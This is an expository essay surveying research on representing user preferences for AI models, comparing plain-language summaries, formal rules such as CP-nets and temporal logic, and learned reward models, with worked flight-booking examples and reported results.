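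Better ways of finding out what a person prefers cannot settle which preferences should count when they conflict. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and broad values. Late at night, the traveller wants the cheapest flight, although she has resolved to take trains within Europe. The assistant may have recorded both preferences accurately, and more evidence will only confirm that she holds both. If she can see them side by side, she can tell the assistant which one to follow.

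## What is gained and lost when preferences are written in plain language?

The traveller can see two conflicting preferences side by side only if she can read the record of them. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, by Filip Radlinski and colleagues at Google, proposes a readable record. One program would summarise a person's ratings and viewing history in a text of limited length, and another would choose films for her using only that summary, so she could read all the information about her that the recommender used. In an earlier system by two of the same researchers, users could read sentences about their taste and remove parts of them, but the recommender also relied on numerical weights that the sentences left out.

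The researchers illustrate the idea with an invented viewer who liked *Star Trek* and *The Shawshank Redemption* and disliked *The Hangover*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Memento*. From these and four other ratings, a program infers that she likes science fiction and films about prison, and dislikes romantic comedies, the Second World War and complicated plots. She rewrites most of this description to say that she objects to drunken behaviour on screen but enjoys the more refined romantic comedies, avoids violence unless the cinematography is as good as Tarantino's, and likes her science fiction hopeful, especially at the end of the week. Nine ratings could never have shown what she wants to watch at the end of the week, but she could explain it in a few words. She could also describe tastes she hopes to acquire, or take the same description to another service.

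Radlinski and colleagues warn that a user and a system may interpret the same words differently. "Star Wars" can mean one film, a series or a fictional universe. "Funny" means different things to different people, so a system can misinterpret a description even after the user has checked it. For example, a user who has dry wit in mind might approve "likes funny films" and then get slapstick recommendations. Rereading the description won't help her find the problem, because she still agrees with it.

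The researchers also expect that a longer summary can capture more of a person's taste but takes more effort to check, while a short one has to describe either part of that taste exactly or all of it roughly. Many people would struggle to write either kind because they describe their tastes in general terms, such as "I like sci-fi". The researchers suggest offering them ready-made phrases to choose from.

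### What the flight sentence leaves open

The traveller's record shows how much a true sentence can omit:

> She prefers nonstop flights and dislikes leaving at dawn, and will pay a few hundred dollars more to have both.

Suppose she means $400 by "a few hundred dollars". The sentence then gives a price for the two features together, but not for either alone. The three sets of weights below all fit the sentence and give the same 73% chance that she picks flight A over flight B. But they give different chances that she picks a nonstop at 06:00 over a one-stop at 10:00 when both cost the same.

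| Weights (per $100, nonstop, late departure) | Worth of a nonstop route | Worth of a late departure | Probability of choosing the 06:00 nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3, 1) | $300 | $100 | 0.88 |
| (−1, 2, 2) | $200 | $200 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 1, 3) | $100 | $300 | 0.12 |

The traveller could honestly approve the sentence whichever row describes her. An assistant that had only the sentence would have to guess.

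The sentence doesn't show how consistently she follows these preferences either, and it lists no exceptions. She may be willing to pay $400 more on a $1,500 fare but not on a $150 one, or only when her employer is paying. Even "dawn" is unclear, because the sun rises in London before five in June and after eight in December. A language model could reasonably classify a 07:00 flight at Christmas differently than she would.

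More sentences could close each of these gaps, but then she would have more to check. Loose wording also has advantages. If she mentions that her father is in hospital, a language model can infer that a dawn flight is now acceptable, whereas the three weights have no place for that information. And if she has no exact price in mind, "a few hundred dollars" is a more accurate record than "$400".

### Writing the summary from what a user does

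Few people will write such a record unprompted, so researchers have had language models write it from other evidence. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues used the corrections people make to an assistant's drafts. In their example, a user cuts an assistant's one-paragraph summary of a farming article down to three bullet points. A language model infers a preference from this edit and earlier ones, then takes it into account in the next draft. The goal is to minimise the user's total editing. Their algorithm, CIPHER, did better than the alternatives on two tasks, but GPT-4 stood in for the user, and they left trials with people for later. They also note that an edit can have several interpretations. The user may like bullet points, may want less text, or may have needed three points for a particular slide.

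Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, trained the model that writes the summary. They had found that untrained models often summarised the wrong thing. Given a user who simply preferred one kind of pet, an untrained model might describe a taste for short, factual answers. Their method, called PLUS, works as follows:

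1. A language model, the summariser, reads a few of the user's past conversations and writes a summary of under 50 words. Usually it can also see which of two responses she preferred.
2. A reward model reads the summary together with two new responses and scores each response. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability that she prefers the first.
3. The researchers keep the summariser fixed and adjust the reward model to give a higher probability to the response she really chose.
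4. They then keep the reward model fixed and train the summariser by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.
5. They alternate between the two kinds of training, so that each model adapts to the other.

With z for the summary, the summariser's reward is

log P(chosen over rejected, given z)

A summary scores −0.11 if it leads the reward model to give the right response a 90% chance, and −0.69 if it leaves that chance at 50%. The researchers count a summary as good if it helps to predict choices, so they never specify what it should contain.

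The experiments with PLUS used three datasets. In Pets, half of the simulated users prefer to hear about cats and half about dogs, and a harder version tests the trained models on users who prefer rabbits or birds. UltraFeedback is a collection of rated chatbot responses, which earlier researchers had used to build simulated users with different priorities. PRISM contains conversations between 1,500 real people in 75 countries and about 20 language models. The table gives the percentage of choices that a small reward model predicted correctly.

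| Test | Bradley–Terry, same for all users | Past examples instead of a summary | Summary, untrained summariser | PLUS | Given the user's true or self-reported priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats or dogs | 44.1 | 100 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Pets, rabbits or birds | 49.5 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 93.7 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two priorities | 58.1 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 69.4 | 69.0 |
| UltraFeedback, four priorities | 52.7 | 57.3 | 56.4 | 61.8 | 71.4 |
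| PRISM, known users | 59.8 | 60.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| PRISM, new users | 62.9 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 62.3 |

Nam and colleagues report that PLUS improved accuracy by 11 to 77% over the Bradley–Terry model, which treats all users alike. The 11% is a relative gain on UltraFeedback with four priorities, where a larger reward model's accuracy rose from 56.25% to 62.45%. The 77% is for cats and dogs, but the accuracies in the paper imply a relative gain of 126%. Whichever figure is right, Bradley–Terry is a weak baseline because it has no information about the user and can only guess which animal she prefers.

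They also report a 25% improvement over the best other personalised method with new users and topics, although the accuracies of 93.7% and 72.5% imply 29%. This result comes from the test with rabbits and birds, where the best other method read past examples instead of a summary. Much of the benefit seems to come from using words at all, since a sentence about rabbits can guide a reward model trained only on cats and dogs. Even the untrained summariser reached 85.8%, while a method that stored each user as a list of numbers scored 44.8%.

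The advantage did not extend to new users. On PRISM, PLUS was three points better than Bradley–Terry for users it had trained on, but three points worse for 308 users it hadn't. Nam and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry, which isn't personalized, did well by predicting what most people prefer, and that PRISM is too small for such a varied group.

With PLUS summaries of these 308 people, GPT-4o won 72% of comparisons against its own default responses. The judge was another reward model, not a person, and it had access to each user's survey ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity. A reward model with those ratings predicted new users' real choices only 62.3% of the time (bottom row of the table). In a more convincing test, GPT-4o had to pick the response that each new user had preferred. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.1% with the summary. GPT-4.1 scored 74.35% with or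 without it, so the summaries may add less as models improve.

### Can a different model use the summary?

Because PLUS trains the writer and the reader of the summary together, they could settle on a private code. "Likes detail" might come to stand for some other trait that the reward model has learnt to associate with those words. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POPI*, offer a way to test for this. They divide personalisation into two steps:

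z = f(s) and y = g(x, z)

The inference model f turns what is known about the user, s, into a summary z. The generator g then uses the summary and a prompt x to produce the response y. Only the summary connects the two models, so a different generator should be able to use the same summary. If the summary stops working with the new generator, it probably reflected quirks of the old one.

Chen and colleagues first train the inference model, f, while the generator, g, stays fixed. The inference model writes several summaries of the same user, and training favours the summaries that most raise the probability of the response she preferred relative to the one she rejected. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model's language helps keep the summaries readable, and also made them shorter. An optional second stage also trains the generator.

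They gave the summaries to eight other language models without further training. The tasks were explaining science to people at five levels of education, writing reviews, and role play with a wide range of characters. Given a description of each simulated user, GPT-4o judged whether a model's personalised response was better than its default one. The table shows average win rates.

| What the eight models received | Explanations | Reviews | Role play |
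|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the user's choices | 63.1% | 62.9% | 43.0% |
| Summary from an untrained model | 55.8% | 54.3% | 47.6% |
| POPI summary | 70.8% | 79.9% | 52.6% |

The POPI summaries helped all eight models write explanations and reviews. For explanations, the summaries were about 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long, while the examples were more than 3,000. In role play, however, three of the eight models did worse with the summary than with no information about the user.

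A summary can also lose information that a capable model would have used. On explanations, DeepSeek-R1 won 79% of comparisons when given the original examples and 71% when given the summary. Claude 4 Sonnet also did slightly better with the examples. Chen and colleagues found a similar loss on a large set of forum discussions, where the generator, when they trained it as well, was 2 to 3.5 points more accurate with the original data than with summaries. On the other three tasks, trained generators were more accurate with summaries.

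The successful transfers show that different language models can interpret the summaries in similar ways, so a private code is unlikely, at least for explanations and reviews. This similarity is less surprising given that the models are trained on much the same text, and the user may still read the words differently.

### Deciding when to change the text

A model that rewrites the record after every correction may replace a good sentence because of one careless remark. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system designed to prevent this. A language model starts with sample requests that have several reasonable answers, such as "Get me something to drink with my sandwich". It generates questions for the user about the preferences that would decide between the answers, such as whether she likes cold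 drinks, and turns her replies into a numbered list of rules.

The user then accepts or corrects each decision. CLIPR checks its accuracy in batches, and once it has a record to compare with, it considers asking another question only if

average accuracy − latest accuracy > α × standard deviation

where the researchers usually set α to 1.5. If her reply leads the model to propose new rules, CLIPR tries them on decisions that she has already judged. It adopts them only if

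accuracy(new rules) ≥ accuracy(old rules)

To test this safeguard, Hyk and Saisubramanian had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers. CLIPR still accepted 2 of 14 proposed revisions on kitchen tasks, 5 of 13 on tidying a house and 1 of 6 on fetching objects. But its accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without the safeguard.

The check can only use decisions that have already come up. A false rule about trains would pass if the user had only ever booked flights, because it would leave the accuracy unchanged. If the traveller changes her mind and resolves to take trains within Europe, CLIPR would reject the new rule because it conflicts with the flights she approved before. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences are stable and intend the check to catch errors in elicitation. An assistant that used it would need to let the user's explicit decisions override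 it.

With simulated users, CLIPR's decisions were more accurate than those of GATE, the interview method that keeps the whole transcript (83% against 64% in the kitchen, 48% against 34% for tidying and 67% against 60% for fetching objects). The researchers credit the explicit rules, but CLIPR could also revise its rules during the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing them down. In a study with 30 people, CLIPR was right in 84% of familiar kitchen situations and GATE in 69.5%. In less familiar situations, the difference was not significant (87.3% against 85.3%).

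### Readable summaries can still be wrong

Researchers often describe these summaries as transparent because people can read them. But the training rewards prediction, not truth. Chen and colleagues show this in a formula for the loss L, the quantity that POPI's training tries to make small:

L ≥ H − I(choice; z | x)

H is the uncertainty about the user's choice given only the prompt, and training can't change it. I is the information the summary adds about her choice, so training pushes the summary to contain more of it. A false sentence scores as well under this formula as a true one that predicts her choices equally well, and recording a preference that the training choices never tested doesn't improve the score.

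Some published summaries misstate the user's preferences. Nam and colleagues present one PLUS summary as a success because it correctly identifies a user who prefers cats, but it also describes her as "excluding topics related to dogs or human effects". This simulated user simply prefers cats to dogs, so she might still enjoy an article about dogs, and "human effects" has nothing to do with her preference. The additions did no harm in a test where every choice was between a cat and a dog. In a summary of a real PRISM user, the model wrote that "the assistant prefers clear explanations", confusing the assistant with the user.

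One of POPI's summaries, for a simulated child in middle school, recommends simple definitions and a casual tone. It also states that responses "may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy". A child may well want to avoid jargon, but few children would want inaccurate answers. The response that followed described a thermostat turning on the heating when the room was too hot. The summary may not have caused this error, but anyone who read the summary would have had reason to correct its wording.

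Omissions from a summary are harder for a user to notice than errors, because she has to think of the missing preferences herself. On UltraFeedback with four priorities, the reward model was right 71.4% of the time when given the user's true priorities and 61.8% when given a PLUS summary. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the summariser was given only two to four past examples and some priorities may not have affected those choices.

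A model may also read too much into an accurate phrase. Nam and colleagues describe a user whose summary included autonomy among the things she valued. When she asked about the appeal of cats, GPT-4 replied that their autonomy might match her "appreciation for independence". Nam and colleagues present this as successful personalisation, but the summary was about the kind of answers she liked, and she may not have expected the model to apply it to her choice of pet.

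Few studies have people check these summaries. Nam and colleagues compare a few summaries with the users' survey answers, and suggest that a future system could show people their summaries and invite edits. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues report asking anyone whether a summary was right. In Hyk and Saisubramanian's study, 96.7% of the 30 participants agreed that CLIPR's rules accurately represented their preferences. However, the study used a fixed preference profile for all the methods, so their agreement may partly show that the rules matched the profile. People can also miss small errors. In one conversation from the study, a participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR wrote "after lunch". Someone who eats at noon could approve that rule and then be unable to get a coffee at 1 pm.

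As precautions, Radlinski and colleagues propose that a profile separate what the user has confirmed from what the system has only inferred, and that the system state how it interprets an ambiguous phrase. For the traveller, the assistant could follow the sentence about nonstop flights with an example of how it would act on it: "At the same price, I would book the 06:00 nonstop rather than the 10:00 one-stop." She may never have thought about what each feature is worth to her, but she can probably tell whether she would want that flight.

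## What can be checked when preferences are written as formal rules?

The example of the 06:00 nonstop shows the traveller how the assistant interprets her sentence in one case, but a language model may interpret the same sentence differently in another. A symbolic representation removes that uncertainty because a program can work out what the rules imply for every flight, including those nobody has considered yet. But the traveller has to express what she wants in terms the program already defines.

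### Constraints, conditional preferences and rules about sequences

A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable option must meet, such as "leaves at 08:00 or later and lands by 11:00". A program can check a flight against it by comparing two pairs of times. It can also work out when no flight could pass. If the fastest flight takes two hours and the destination is two hours ahead, a flight that leaves at 08:00 lands at noon at the earliest. The assistant can tell the traveller this before searching. But a constraint doesn't rank the flights that pass, and if none do, it doesn't show which would be the least bad.

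Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, rank options. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) build them from statements of the form "given this, I prefer that, all else being equal". For each feature, the user names the other features, called its parents, that affect which value she prefers. She then gives her preferred value for each combination of the parents' values.

Take a second traveller, who always prefers to leave late. When he does leave late, he likes to have a stop so that he can eat a proper lunch. When he has to leave early, he wants to sleep through the flight, so he prefers a nonstop. His network has departure time as the parent of route:

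| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | None | Late over early |
| Route | Late departure | One-stop over nonstop |
| Route | Early departure | Nonstop over one-stop |

"All else being equal" means that each row compares only flights that differ in that one feature. This is enough to rank all four kinds of flight:

1. Late one-stop beats late nonstop, because he prefers a stop when he leaves late.
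2. Late nonstop beats early nonstop, because the route is the same and late is better.
3. Early nonstop beats early one-stop, because he prefers a nonstop when he leaves early.

From best to worst, the full order is therefore late one-stop, late nonstop, early nonstop, early one-stop. He may not have noticed when he filled in the table that he would rather leave late on the route he likes less than leave early on the route he likes more. Boutilier and colleagues find the same pattern in an example about soup and wine, and call it somewhat surprising. Going against a preference about a parent feature is worse than going against one about a feature that depends on it.

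Additive weights can't produce this order. Let d be the points for a late departure and n the points for a nonstop route. If late one-stop beats late nonstop, then d > d + n, so n must be negative. But if early nonstop beats early one-stop, n must be positive, and it can't be both. A model can produce the order if it adds a weight for the combination. With 4 points for late, 1 for nonstop and −2 for a flight that is both, the four scores are 4, 3, 1 and 0, in the right order. But someone has to know that the combination matters, and ten features have 45 possible pairs.

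The network also can't express how much money a feature is worth. Suppose he adds price, always preferring a lower one, and has to choose between a late flight at $400 and an early one on the same route at $300. The late flight has the better departure time but the worse price, so the network doesn't rank the two. Boutilier and colleagues accept this, since preferences stated with all else equal don't cover trade-offs. Under the first traveller's weights (−1, 2, 2), a late departure is worth $200, but a CP-net can't record that figure. An extension called TCP-nets lets a user state that one feature matters more than another, for example that on a night flight a good seat matters more than the airline, but not how many dollars the seat is worth. CP-nets also leave out risk, so they couldn't record why Kate books the mediocre restaurant.

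Constraints and CP-nets both judge the booking that the assistant ends up with. Some preferences concern the order in which it acts, and for these there is temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A traveller who wants to approve a flight before the assistant pays for it could have the rule

¬pay W approve

where ¬ means "not" and W means "until, if ever". The plan "search, approve, pay" satisfies the rule and "search, pay, approve" violates it at the second step, although both plans buy the same ticket. The plan "search, approve, pay, pay" also satisfies it, because the rule stops applying after the first approval. If she meant that every payment needs its own approval, this is the wrong formula, and a program that enforces it perfectly will let the second payment through.

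### What a program can answer, and at what cost

A program can find the best option in a CP-net by starting with the features that have no parents and giving each feature its preferred value in turn. For the second traveller, it chooses a late departure and then a one-stop flight. If only early flights are left, it fixes "early" and chooses a nonstop flight. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of features, as long as the network has no cycles, meaning no feature depends on itself through a chain of others. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system for displaying medical records that works this way. When a viewer enlarges one scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and rearranges the other images and notes to fit the preferences of the doctor who prepared the record.

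It is harder to determine whether the statements imply that a person prefers one option to another. The program has to find a chain of single-feature improvements that leads from the worse option to the better one, as in the three steps above. If a network without cycles has no such chain in either direction, the statements don't rank the two options. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers meat to fish as a main course, wants exactly one fish dish in the meal, and likes white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. Of the eight possible dinners, the network leaves only one pair unranked: meat with vegetable soup and white wine, and fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner violates two less important preferences, and the fish dinner violates one more important preference. An assistant with this record could identify the unranked pair and ask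 the diner to choose, whereas a language model that read the same preferences as prose might pick a dinner without asking.

Consistency is automatic in a network without cycles, because some ranking always fits it. But people do have preferences that run in circles. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, describe someone who likes red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but also white wine with fish and fish with white wine. These preferences are consistent, and no network without cycles can represent them. Four equally innocent statements about flights are not consistent:

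- If I leave late, I prefer a nonstop.
- If I fly nonstop, I prefer to leave early.
- If I leave early, I prefer a stop.
- If I have a stop, I prefer to leave late.

An assistant that followed these statements would exchange a late one-stop flight for a late nonstop, then for an early nonstop, then for an early one-stop, and then for the late one-stop it began with. A program can detect the loop and show the user which statements cause it.

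The table below gives the computational complexity of these checks. Every known method for solving an NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder.

| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does this flight meet the constraints? | One check per constraint |
| Could any combination of features meet them all? | NP-complete in general |
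| Which option is best in a CP-net without cycles? | Grows with the number of features |
| Does a CP-net imply that one option is better than another? | Grows with the square of the number of features if each has two values and at most one parent; NP-complete for some other networks without cycles; PSPACE-complete in general |
| Is a CP-net consistent? | Always, without cycles; PSPACE-complete in general |
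| Does this plan violate a temporal rule? | Grows with the length of the plan times the length of the rule |
| Could any plan satisfy all the temporal rules? | PSPACE-complete |

Goldsmith and colleagues proved the general results for CP-nets. They also point out that constraints make checking harder. When the chain of improvements may pass through options that the constraints forbid, checking that no allowed option beats a given one is also PSPACE-complete.

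These figures describe the worst case as the number of features grows, which one person booking a flight rarely faces. Ten features with two values each give 1,024 kinds of flight, and a computer can compare them all in a moment. Forty features give about a trillion. Often it is enough to list flights in an order that never contradicts the network. This doesn't require proving that each flight is better than the next, and Boutilier and colleagues show that a program can sort the list quickly if the network has no cycles.

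### When the vocabulary lacks a word

All of these checks work only if the program can already determine whether a flight is "late" or "nonstop". If the traveller wants to avoid tight connections and the program has no symbol for them, she can't write the rule. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) presents PRESCA, a system that lets a user add a missing concept by relating it to one the system already has.

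Their example is a simplified version of the game Minecraft, in which an agent has to deliver a ladder. It can build one from planks, or it can enter a storage area, take a broken ladder and repair it. The user wants it to stay out of the storage area, but the agent sees only images and has no concept of a storage area. It does know when it is holding a broken ladder. PRESCA uses that knowledge as follows:

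1. The user tells the system that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder.
2. The agent moves at random until it picks one up. The moment just before must be an example of being in the storage area.
3. The agent takes short walks from such moments to find more likely examples, and collects random moments as likely counterexamples. The user labels each one.
4. The system trains an image classifier on the labels, and the agent loses points whenever the classifier detects the storage area.
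5. The concept joins the vocabulary, so later users can refer to it without teaching it again.

The known concept can also be several steps away. If the system recognises only a ladder that has reached its destination, for example, it first learns the concepts in between. These don't need to be learned as accurately, so the system asks the user to mark the relevant part of a few images and then labels similar images itself.

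The experiment used ten maps, each a seven-by-seven grid. The researchers gave an ordinary agent extra points for picking up the broken ladder so that it would break the user's rule. Both this agent and the PRESCA agent delivered the ladder on every map, but the ordinary agent entered the storage area every time and the PRESCA agent never did. Teaching the concept took 303 labels when the known concept was one step away and 382 when it was three steps away, plus 30 marked images. Without the automatic labelling, the three-step version took 689 labels.

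This early demonstration used a simulated user who answered every question correctly and an easy concept, a storage area visible as a green region. Soni and colleagues expected their method to need fewer answers than labelling random images or comparing pairs of behaviours, but the experiment didn't test either alternative. They also don't report the classifier's accuracy separately, so the perfect record on ten maps is the only evidence that it had learned the concept. At five seconds each, the 303 labels would take a user about 25 minutes, which is a long time to spend on a preference to avoid one room.

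### Rules that anyone can recompute

A language model can now apply many concepts from a short description, without any labelling by the user. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) present Symbolic Preference Labeling, which uses a language model to supply the symbols and explicit rules to decide which of two chatbot responses is better, for use in safety training. The rules express a policy that the researchers wrote rather than one user's wishes, but a personal assistant could keep a user's rules in the same form.

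The language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, first assigns a topic to the user's request and answers nine yes-or-no questions. Five are about the request, such as whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and four are about the response, such as whether it is mainly a refusal. Eight rules then give each response one of five verdicts, which rank from best to worst:

1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
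3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The response with the higher verdict wins. If the verdicts are equal or no rule applies, the pair gets no label.

In the first pair in the dataset, someone asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertisements by lawyers, based on a passage. The first response discusses them and the second declines. The language model marked the topic as benign, so under the rules the first response counted as helpful compliance and the second as an unjustified refusal. Anyone who disagrees with the label can see whether they dispute the marking of the topic as benign, the judgement that the second response was a refusal, the rule or the ranking.

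Lyu and Rahmani checked the rules exhaustively with a solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, and confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. Of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes, 476 fall under no rule. The researchers started with 481 pairs of responses and excluded 11 with equal verdicts and 5 that included a response no rule covered, which left 465. They recomputed all 465 labels and every exclusion from the stored attributes and rules, without running the language model again.

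They then trained another model, Gemma-4-12B-it, on the 465 pairs five times, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On average, the trained models refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and 85.0% of 655 toxic requests. The results varied little between seeds, but they don't show whether the rules helped, because this part of the study had no other training method to compare with.

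A second experiment compared the rules with direct verdicts from the same Llama model acting as a judge. It used the 443 pairs on which the judge had a preference, and the judge disagreed with the rules on 93 of them. Models trained on the rules' labels refused 5.1 percentage points fewer harmless requests than models trained on the judge's labels (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5), with no detectable difference on toxic requests. This slightly favours the rules, but the rule-based method had selected the pairs, and Lyu and Rahmani designed the comparison after seeing their first results. Most answers to harmless requests also reached the length limit, so fewer refusals don't necessarily mean more useful answers.

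### A correct proof about the wrong flight

Lyu and Rahmani distinguish between reproducing a label and getting the attributes right. To test the attributes of requests, they compared the language model's answers on 200 requests with the majority view of six people.

| Attribute of the request | Agreement with the human raters |
|---|---|
| Fictional setting | 100% |
| Historical setting | 96.9% |
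| Asks for a specific method | 93.7% |
| Topic | 78.6% |
| Framed as learning or research | 78.5% |
| Asks for step-by-step instructions | 76.4% |

The percentages leave out tied votes and unusable answers. The figure for topic is probably too low, because the raters had four topics to choose from and the model had ten. The figure for step-by-step instructions is more worrying, because in all 43 disagreements the model marked a request for instructions where the raters marked none.

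One such error can reverse a label. A history student might ask why a famous poisoner went undetected for so long, and receive one response that explains and another that refuses. The topic is sensitive, but the question is historical and doesn't ask for instructions, so under the rules the explanation counts as helpful compliance and the refusal as unjustified. If the model wrongly records that the question asks for instructions, the explanation becomes harmful compliance and the refusal becomes justified. The label then favours the refusal, and anyone who recomputes it from the record will get the same wrong answer.

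The same can happen with flights. Airlines call a flight "direct" if it keeps one flight number, even if it lands on the way. A program that treats "direct" as "nonstop" can validly prove that such a flight satisfies the traveller's rule. PRESCA has this weakness too, since its agent avoids whatever the classifier labels as the storage area. In each case, the guarantee covers the formula but not the step that turns the world into symbols. Repeating that step doesn't make it reliable. Lyu and Rahmani cite a study in which two language-model judges gave highly consistent verdicts on repeated runs but were severely biased by the order of the responses.

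A defender of formal rules can reply that being able to test this step separately is an advantage. If a judge gives only a verdict and it is wrong, people can't tell which part of the judge's reasoning failed. Lyu and Rahmani could identify "asks for step-by-step instructions" as a weak point without reconsidering any rules. Someone could then improve that one attribute and recompute every label. The tests are also reusable, because once a developer has checked "nonstop" against airline timetables, every user's rules can rely on it. Lyu and Rahmani also cite Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), who found that small models combined with temporal logic detected rule violations at least as well as leading language models acting as judges.

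This reply is largely right, but separate tests have to cover the cases that matter. In Lyu and Rahmani's test, the model gave a usable answer for 96% of requests. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, where it wrote messages of support instead of filling in the attributes. The researchers didn't check the four attributes of responses against human judgement or measure how often a wrong attribute led to a wrong label. Small errors can also add up. If a verdict depends on four attributes and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, all four are right only 81% of the time. Some of those errors won't change the verdict, but only a test of complete labels can show how many change it.

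A test also needs a correct answer to compare with. For "nonstop", a timetable provides one. When six raters judged whether each of 200 requests was framed as learning or research, they tied on 20, so there was sometimes no majority view to match. For "a tight connection", the right answer depends on the traveller. PRESCA keeps each new concept for later users, assuming they will all understand it the same way. That is reasonable for a concept like "storage area", but someone who walks slowly may need an hour between flights, while another user would call a connection tight only at twenty minutes.

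## Can a learned preference model be made readable and editable?

A learned representation doesn't need a definition of "a tight connection". If the traveller keeps turning down flights with 40 minutes between them, a model fitted to her choices will score such flights lower. It can also record how much money an extra half hour is worth to her, which a sentence tends to leave vague and a rule turns into a threshold. But she can't correct the result because she can't read it.

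### Storing a person as numbers

One approach gives every user a reward model of her own. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, train a neural network for each user while she talks to a chatbot. For each request, the language model writes two answers. It builds the first by choosing, at every step, the next token with the highest value of

base probability + ω · r

The base probability is the probability the language model assigns to the token, r is the network's estimate of how much the user will like the text so far, and ω sets the weight of that estimate. The second answer also gets a bonus for text where the network's estimate is uncertain, which makes the user's choice between the answers more informative. After each choice, the software refits the network with the Bradley–Terry model and leaves the language model unchanged.

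In these tests, GPT-4o simulated users who preferred creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. Qu and colleagues report that their method did better than several alternatives, including a prompt that stated the preference. But each of these preferences can be stated in one word, so the tests don't show whether the network could learn a preference that the user can't describe.

A network that learns from one person's choices alone ignores what other people's choices could teach it. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) gives each user her own adjustments to a common reward model, and builds all the adjustments partly from the same numbers. An earlier method, variational preference learning, uses one reward model for everybody and reduces each person to a latent vector, a list of numbers that the software infers because it can't observe them. Poddar, Wan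 and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe two networks that train together. An encoder reads a few of a user's choices and produces a probability distribution over vectors z. The reward model then reads z along with each option that it scores. Training maximises

average of log P(her choice | z) − KL(q(z | her choices), p(z))

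The first part is high when the vectors help to predict what she chose. The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a standard distribution p, and keeps q close to p unless moving away improves the predictions enough. Because the encoder produces a distribution, the system can identify where its estimate of a user is uncertain and ask the question that would help most.

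Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10 to 25% over existing methods on language tasks where users' preferences conflict. However, the vectors can stop carrying information about the user, a failure called posterior collapse. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows cases where people with different tastes end up with indistinguishable vectors.

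A simpler design, reward factorization, describes each person as a weighted mix of scoring functions that all users share. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *LoRe* (2025) both use the form

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

where each φ is a shared function and each w is one user's weight on it. For a new user, the software has to fit only the weights, so a few choices may be enough. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) objects that these methods store each weight as a single number with no measure of uncertainty. A weight fitted to three choices then looks as reliable as one fitted to three hundred.

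### Why the numbers have no key

The weighted mix resembles the flight weights (−1, 2, 2), but a developer can't simply look up what each function measures, because nothing in training makes the functions match anything a person would name.

Leave price aside and suppose that one assistant scores flights on "nonstop" and "late departure". Another uses two mixtures, "nonstop plus late" and "nonstop minus late". In the first assistant, the weights (2, 2) describe a traveller who values both features equally. In the other, they describe a traveller who doesn't care when she leaves:

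2(nonstop + late) + 2(nonstop − late) = 4 nonstop

With suitable weights, each assistant can reproduce all of the other's predictions, so the software could not determine from any number of choices which pair of functions to use.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give the general version. If V holds the shared functions and w a user's weights, then for any invertible matrix R,

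(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

so the software can replace V with VR and w with R⁻¹w without changing a single prediction. *LoRe* reduces this freedom by requiring weights that are never negative and add up to 1. But with one shared function, it then can't represent two people with opposite tastes, and its functions still don't come with names. Only the combined direction Vw stays the same, so Eldagla and colleagues interpret that and leave the individual weights alone.

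They also tested how much of the direction is personal. They split each user's weights into the population average and her deviation from it, then fitted the model to two collections of real choices. One was PRISM, the international set of chatbot conversations that Nam and colleagues used to test written summaries. The other came from 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 choices each. On Community Alignment, the shared direction was about three percentage points more accurate than a ready-made reward model, and removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. In both collections, a user's own direction predicted her choices about as well as another randomly chosen user's direction did.

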